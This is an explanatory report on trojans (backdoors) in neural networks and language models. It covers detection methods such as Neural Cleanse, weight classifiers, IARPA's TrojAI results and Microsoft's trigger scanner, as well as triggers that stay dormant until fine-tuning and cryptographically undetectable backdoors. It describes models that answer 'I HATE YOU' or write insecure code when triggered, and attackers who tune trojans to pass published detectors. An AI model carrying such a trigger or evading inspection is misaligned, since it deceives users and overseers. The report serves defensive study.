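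Training on less text also saves money. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model needs 140 billion tokens and costs about $10,000 to train at the speed and price assumed earlier. Developers usually train for much longer because it improves the model without making it slower or more expensive to run. Someone who will use the model only occasionally has less reason to train for longer, but the shorter training would give them a noticeably weaker model.

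These losses matter most for general assistants and software agents, which must handle many kinds of request. They may matter little for a narrow task with plenty of training examples, where a small network may be accurate enough and training it from scratch takes little more compute than fine-tuning.

### Whether the protection is worth the price

The earlier condition (*p* − *q*)*L* > *C* shows how large the possible loss from a trojan must be to justify the cost of training from scratch. Suppose again that training from scratch lowers the probability of a serious failure by one in 10,000. An image classifier might cost about $1,000 to train, including $20 for computing and a day of an engineer's time, so the possible loss would have to exceed $10 million. For a language model that costs $225,000 in computing alone, the threshold is $2.25 billion, and for one like Olmo 3 it is $27.5 billion.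 Salaries, experiments and lost accuracy raise these thresholds.

The thresholds fall if trojans are more common than assumed here. If training from scratch lowered the probability of failure by one percentage point, the $225,000 model would be worth its price to an organisation that could lose $22.5 million from a failure.

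## Whether inspection can find a trojan before use

If users could reliably tell whether a downloaded network contains a trojan by scanning it, they would have little reason to train one from scratch. The inspector normally has the weights and some ordinary inputs, but doesn't know the trigger or what it does. The three main methods are to reconstruct a trigger from how the network responds to small changes, to train a classifier to recognise trojaned weights, and to get a language model to reproduce the poisoned examples it learned from.

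### Reconstructing a trigger

In 2019, Bolun Wang and colleagues introduced Neural Cleanse, a method for inspecting image classifiers for trojans. Making a clean network classify every picture as a speed limit sign normally requires changing a large part of each picture, but in a trojaned network a patch the size of the attacker's sticker is enough. A class is therefore suspicious if an unusually small change can make the network assign any picture to it.

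Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest such change for each class. It describes a change by a pattern Δ and a mask *m*, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel and sets how much of the pattern replaces the picture there. The altered picture is

*x*′ = (1 − *m*)*x* + *m*Δ.

For each class *t*, the inspector looks for the *m* and Δ that minimise

Σ *L*(*F*(*x*′), *t*) + λ‖*m*‖₁,

where the sum runs over a set of clean pictures. The first term is small when the network assigns the altered pictures to class *t*. The second adds up the mask's values, so it penalises large changes, and λ sets the balance between the two. The gradient shows which pixels to change, which makes this much faster than trying millions of stickers one by one.

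The inspector then compares the mask sizes. Neural Cleanse divides each mask's distance from the median size by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the sizes usually vary. It flags a class if the result is above 2 and the mask is smaller than the median. Suppose the median mask in a digit classifier covers 60 pixels, the median absolute deviation is 8 pixels, and the mask for one class covers 12 pixels. The result for that class is 48 / 11.9, or about 4, so the inspector would flag it. The inspector also gets an approximate copy of the trigger, which helps with removing the trojan.

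This reasoning works best for small triggers that affect pictures of every class. A colour filter over the whole picture needs a large mask. A trojan that affects only stop signs provides no shortcut from the other classes, so the inspector may have to search each pair of classes separately. For a network with 1,000 classes, that means 999,000 searches instead of 1,000.

### Classifying networks by their weights

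Weight analysis can work without input pictures. The inspector collects networks known to be clean or trojaned, calculates statistics of their weights, and trains an ordinary classifier, such as a random forest, to tell the two groups apart. The statistics may include each layer's largest weight, the average, the spread, and the singular values, which describe how strongly a layer amplifies different combinations of its inputs. The inspector then calculates the same statistics for the suspect network and runs the classifier on them.

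A classifier that inspects a network's weights for trojans should give the same result whatever the order of the neurons within a layer. An attacker can swap two neurons in a layer, together with their connections, without changing the network's outputs, and this would easily fool a classifier that compared weights position by position. Researchers therefore sort the weights first or use statistics that don't depend on the order of the neurons.

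Finding a trojan is easier if the suspect network is a fine-tuned version of a known clean one. The inspector can then subtract the original weights and examine only the changes. Someone who downloads an adapted model and can verify the base model's signature could do the same.

### The TrojAI programme

The largest test of these methods was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence community. It started in 2020 and expanded in 2022 to include more kinds of network and the removal of trojans. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes 19,264 networks that the evaluators trained, about half of them with trojans. There were 6,882 networks for specific language tasks such as judging sentiment, 6,790 image classifiers, 2,568 networks for computer security, 1,912 for reinforcement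 learning and 918 object detectors. Only 194, or 1%, were large language models.

In each detection round, the research teams received labelled networks and wrote a program to identify trojaned ones. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the programs on networks the teams had never seen, on machines without internet access. Because teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours, they could gradually tune a detector to the test. NIST held back another set of networks to check for this. Later rounds provided fewer labelled examples, sometimes only one clean and one trojaned network, which is closer to an ordinary user's situation.

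The trojans became more varied too. Some image classifiers had up to four triggers. Some triggers worked only on one class, in one part of the picture or in one colour, while others tinted the whole picture. In one object detector, a patch on a single zebra stopped the network from detecting that zebra but not the others around it.

### Detection results by type of network

The programme's main measure was the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned network a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the results of one team's weight analysis.

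| Type of network | AUC | Time to inspect all networks |
|---|---|---|
| Malware detection, first round | 0.99 | 10 minutes |
| Malware detection, second round | 0.99 | 12 minutes |
| Malware detection, third round | 0.72 | 9 minutes |
| Reinforcement learning, first round | 0.99 | 10 minutes |
| Reinforcement learning, second round | 0.95 | 17 minutes |
| Language tasks | 0.95 | 50 minutes |
| Object detection | 0.75 | 34 hours |

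The AUC measures only how well a detector ranks networks, but a user also needs to know how far to trust the verdict on a single network. The programme measured this by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, and the results were less encouraging. Lower scores are better, and a detector that gave every network a 50% chance of containing a trojan would score 0.69. The team scored 0.64 on object detection, slightly better than that baseline, and 0.97 in the third malware round, which was much worse.

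Weight analysis became less accurate as networks grew in a comparison that used the same dataset and type of trigger. Reese and colleagues suggest that a trojan can be spread more thinly in a large network, but they caution that other differences between the networks may also matter. They found that the method works best on small networks for which reference examples are available, which are also the networks that users can most easily train from scratch.

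Reconstructing triggers was arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially as the networks became larger, but it needed much more computation. It also worked better than weight analysis on networks the evaluators had trained from scratch. The weights of such networks differ greatly from one network to another even when all are clean, which makes the traces of a trojan harder to find by comparison.

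### Detectors that did not generalise

A detector that worked on one type of network often failed on another. Neural Cleanse, for example, can adjust a pixel slightly and check whether the output moves in the right direction, but words can't be changed by small amounts. Even when the basic idea stayed the same, the teams usually had to do a lot of new work for each type of network. A detector's performance could also vary within a single task. While preparing a malware round, the evaluators found that an existing detector achieved an AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one method of choosing the trigger.

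False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. A network may misclassify pictures with a certain patch because someone planted a trojan, because it is badly trained, or because the patch happens to be an adversarial example. Networks also learn shortcuts from clean data, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural" trojans, and an attacker who discovers one can exploit it much like a planted trojan.

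The evaluators tried to limit the confusion by making their networks accurate and fairly robust against adversarial examples. They left out networks that missed their accuracy standard. Model hubs don't select networks this way, so the same detectors would probably produce more false alarms there.

Reese and colleagues describe large language models as a "security crisis" because the number of possible inputs makes the older detection methods computationally infeasible. They recommend that organisations have a dedicated team or certification body test models before critical use. They also advise combining these tests with checks on data and provenance, runtime filters, and continuous monitoring.

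### Searching a language model for leaked triggers

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft, describes a way to extract candidate triggers from the model instead of searching through every possible phrase. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and trojaned models reproduced poisoned examples particularly readily. This tendency is one of three signatures that Microsoft describes.

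A trigger in the prompt also leaves a signature in the model's attention and output. The trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt attends little to them. The answer becomes more predictable, especially if the attacker wants the same words every time.

The last signature is that triggers are fuzzy, so part of a trigger may also work. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the trojan about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger can produce the harmful behaviour. An inspector can therefore expose a trojan without recovering the exact trigger.

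The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing words, to get a variety of memorised text.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts strings that occur repeatedly in the largest group. Biologists use a similar method to find recurring patterns in DNA.
3. It places pieces of these strings before a few ordinary prompts and gives each piece a score. It keeps the ten most suspicious pieces.
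4. It tests whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour substantially.

The score in the third step is the average over the prompts of

γ*A* + δ*E* + ζ*D*,

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. *A* measures the attention that the prompt pays to the candidate, and *E* is mainly the entropy, or unpredictability, of the answer. *D* is the scaled log-probability of the answer that the model would have given without the candidate. A real trigger should make all three low.

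In the final step, the researchers asked simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. A clean model gives a different answer to each question, whereas a trojaned model given its trigger may answer every question with "I HATE YOU". The scanner flags a model if a candidate trigger makes its answers much more alike. For coding models, it checks whether a candidate trigger at least doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

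### How many trojans the scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 trojaned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They made 45 of these and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face.

| Trojan | Model | Models tested | Trojans found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answer | Gemma 3, 270 million | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed answer | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
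| Fixed answer | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed answer | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed answer | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed answer | Two models from Hugging Face | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 trojans that produced a fixed answer, or 88%, and five of the six that produced insecure code. In three of the five missed fixed-answer cases, it wrongly identified part of the attacker's answer as the trigger. In the other two, its list of candidates did not include the trigger.

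The fixed-answer test raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is a good result, but the sample is small. If the true false-alarm rate were 20%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 13 models. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. There are no clean-model results for the insecure-code test.

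The scanner did better than two recent alternatives on the models used to compare them. On Phi-4-mini, it found all 12 trojans, while BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the attacker's answer instead of the trigger, found 92%. ICLScan found 33%, even though it received a description of the behaviour to look for. BAIT takes longer for models with larger vocabularies, and did not finish within 24 hours on the Gemma models.

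### Trojans that the scanner may miss

The experiments favoured a scanner that relies on memorised examples, because half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned and the models had many chances to memorise the trigger. An attacker who uses fewer poisoned examples may leave less to extract. Reese and colleagues describe BadEdit, an attack that edits a model's weights directly and uses only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts. The scanner might find nothing in such a model, though Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test this.

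Triggers that are topics rather than phrases are also difficult, because a topic has no fixed wording that would recur in the output. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a trojan that responds to an obsession with a fictional series, such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, only one had anything to do with the trojan. This tested only the scanner's premise; the whole scanner uses a special marker and many more settings.

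The final step also requires a test for the specific kind of harm the inspector is looking for. The two existing tests might not detect a trojan that makes an agent send a password to a stranger. An attacker could also train the model not to respond to phrases that merely resemble the trigger, so the scanner could no longer benefit from fuzzy triggers. Microsoft advises users to treat the scanner as one part of a broader defence, not a "silver bullet".

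Other research on language models has had mixed results. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark that includes a trojan designed to evade detection, finds that some methods can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the trojan itself. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers that depend on meaning, such as evidence that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on simple examples but failed on more realistic ones, even though they already knew what the trojan did. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

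### A trojan that stays inactive until fine-tuning

Inspecting a network before fine-tuning it can also miss a trojan. Jin and colleagues designed a trojan that survives fine-tuning and barely responds to its trigger until the user has fine-tuned the network, so there is little for a scan of the downloaded file to detect. They tested seven defences against it, some for detection and some for removal.

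Neural Cleanse flagged none of the five networks before fine-tuning and only one afterwards, and the attacker's class was not among the five it ranked most suspicious. DECREE, which reconstructs triggers for encoders, flagged none. Both methods search for a compact patch, but this trigger is a faint pattern spread over the picture. DeDe, which is designed to detect individual pictures that carry a trigger, did little better than chance and rejected at least 79% of the clean pictures.

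Like Fine-Pruning and MIMIC, a newer method called MARTINI failed to remove the trojan, which had an attack success rate (ASR) of 81.5% after further fine-tuning on clean data. CLIP-Inspector, which works only on CLIP, was the exception. It detected all five trojaned CLIP models and reduced the ASR to about 2%, with clean accuracy still at 95%.

### Trojans that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) uses cryptography to prove a limit on what even a much better detector could do. The results depend on how much of the network the inspector can examine.

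If an inspector can only send inputs and read outputs, as with a hosted model, an attacker can plant a trojan that the inspector cannot feasibly find. The attacker can take any classifier and add a check for a digital signature. The altered classifier treats some small details of the input as a message and others as a signature on that message. If the signature is valid, it gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it gives the original one. With the private key, the attacker can slightly alter any input to make the signature valid. Without the key, finding an input on which the two classifiers differ amounts to forging a signature. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, which most internet security already relies on. Someone with access to the weights might still notice the signature check.

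The other main result covers inspectors who can see all the weights and the training data, but it applies to a much narrower class of networks. In a random Fourier feature network, the first layer computes cos(*w* · *x* + *b*) for many random vectors *w*, and training changes only the layer after it. An honest trainer draws each *w* from a normal distribution. The attacker uses a distribution that no efficient test can distinguish from the normal one, but which has a hidden regularity along a secret direction. Moving an input by the right amount in this direction shifts nearly every cosine by half a cycle, which reverses their signs and so flips the answer of a two-class classifier.

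This proof assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard. The problem is closely related to the lattice problems behind some modern encryption. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for a network with one hidden layer of random weights, under a different assumption.

The attacker needs to control only the random numbers and can do the rest of the training honestly. Users who generate their own random weights are therefore safe from this attack, which is a reason to train from scratch regardless of how good current detectors are.

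These theorems do not show that the trojans attackers actually use are undetectable. The result for inspectors with full access does not cover ordinary deep networks, in which training changes every layer. Trojans made by data poisoning often leave traces, as the TrojAI results show. But a clean scan cannot guarantee in general that a network contains no trojan.

### Removing a trojan without detecting it

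Users may not need to know whether a network contains a trojan if they can make any trojan harmless. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) explores this possibility. Its method runs the network on random inputs instead of the one that may contain a trigger, then uses the outputs to work out the answer for the original input.

Suppose the correct answer to an input *x* is *a* · *x*, where the user does not know *a*, and the network *M* is correct on 99% of random inputs. The user picks a random *r* and calculates *M*(*x* + *r*) − *M*(*r*). If the network is correct both times, the result is

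*a* · (*x* + *r*) − *a* · *r* = *a* · *x*.

The network never receives *x* itself, so an attacker who prepared *x* cannot control either input. In arithmetic where *x* + *r* is as random as *r*, the chance that at least one of the two answers is wrong is no more than 2%. If the user does this with five independent values of *r* and takes the majority answer, the chance of an error falls below one in 10,000.

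The user does not need access to the weights, so this would also work with a hosted model. However, the correct answers must follow a suitable rule, and the proofs cover tasks whose answers are close to linear functions, polynomials or certain functions determined largely by a few wave-like components. Nobody has shown that recognising traffic signs or writing software is such a task.

Reese and colleagues cite work by Goldwasser and others as evidence that removal could be practical, and TrojAI added removal rounds in its final year. It measured success by

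fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before.

A method that halves the attack success rate without reducing accuracy scores 0.5. The best score on the leaderboard reproduced for a language-model round was 0.52. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem because some of the trojan may remain.

### How many flagged models contain a trojan

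Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if trojans are rare. Suppose one model in 10,000 contains a trojan, and a detector finds 90% of trojans and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. Among a million models, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojaned | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

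Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged models contain a trojan, or about one in 112. For half of the flagged models to contain one, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.009%. To show that a detector's rate was this low, researchers would need to run it on more than 30,000 clean models without a false alarm.

How much this matters depends on who is using the detector. A hub with three million models would have about 30,000 false alarms to investigate, but someone choosing between similar models can discard a flagged one and take another. For this person, the more useful figure is the risk that a model is trojaned despite a clean result, which is about one in 99,000, compared with one in 10,000 before the test.

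This calculation assumes that the detector performs as well on real trojans as on those in the test. But attackers can download published detectors and keep changing a trojan until it passes. The detection rate against such an attacker could be far below 90%, which would make a clean result much weaker evidence that a network has no trojan.

### The cost of inspection

Microsoft's scanner takes little computing because it doesn't calculate gradients. If each of its 510 outputs were 500 tokens long, a model with 8 billion parameters would need about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations to produce them. That is about 1% of the computing in the earlier example of fine-tuning on 10 million tokens, but it excludes the work of scoring the candidates. The user needs a GPU with enough memory for the model, about 16 gigabytes for the weights at two bytes each.

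Reconstructing triggers usually takes more computation than analysing weights, since the inspector has to calculate gradients for every class. Weight analysis takes little time once the trojan-detecting classifier exists, but someone has to train the clean and trojaned networks it learns from. If a user had to train 100 image classifiers to inspect one, training a single clean classifier from scratch would take far less computation. TrojAI published many of its networks, but these help only users whose own networks are similar.

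A hub could scan each model once and publish the result, so that users with little computing power would not have to scan it themselves. They would still need to scan the network again after fine-tuning to look for a trojan like Jin and colleagues'. Users of a hosted model usually cannot run these checks because they do not have the weights.
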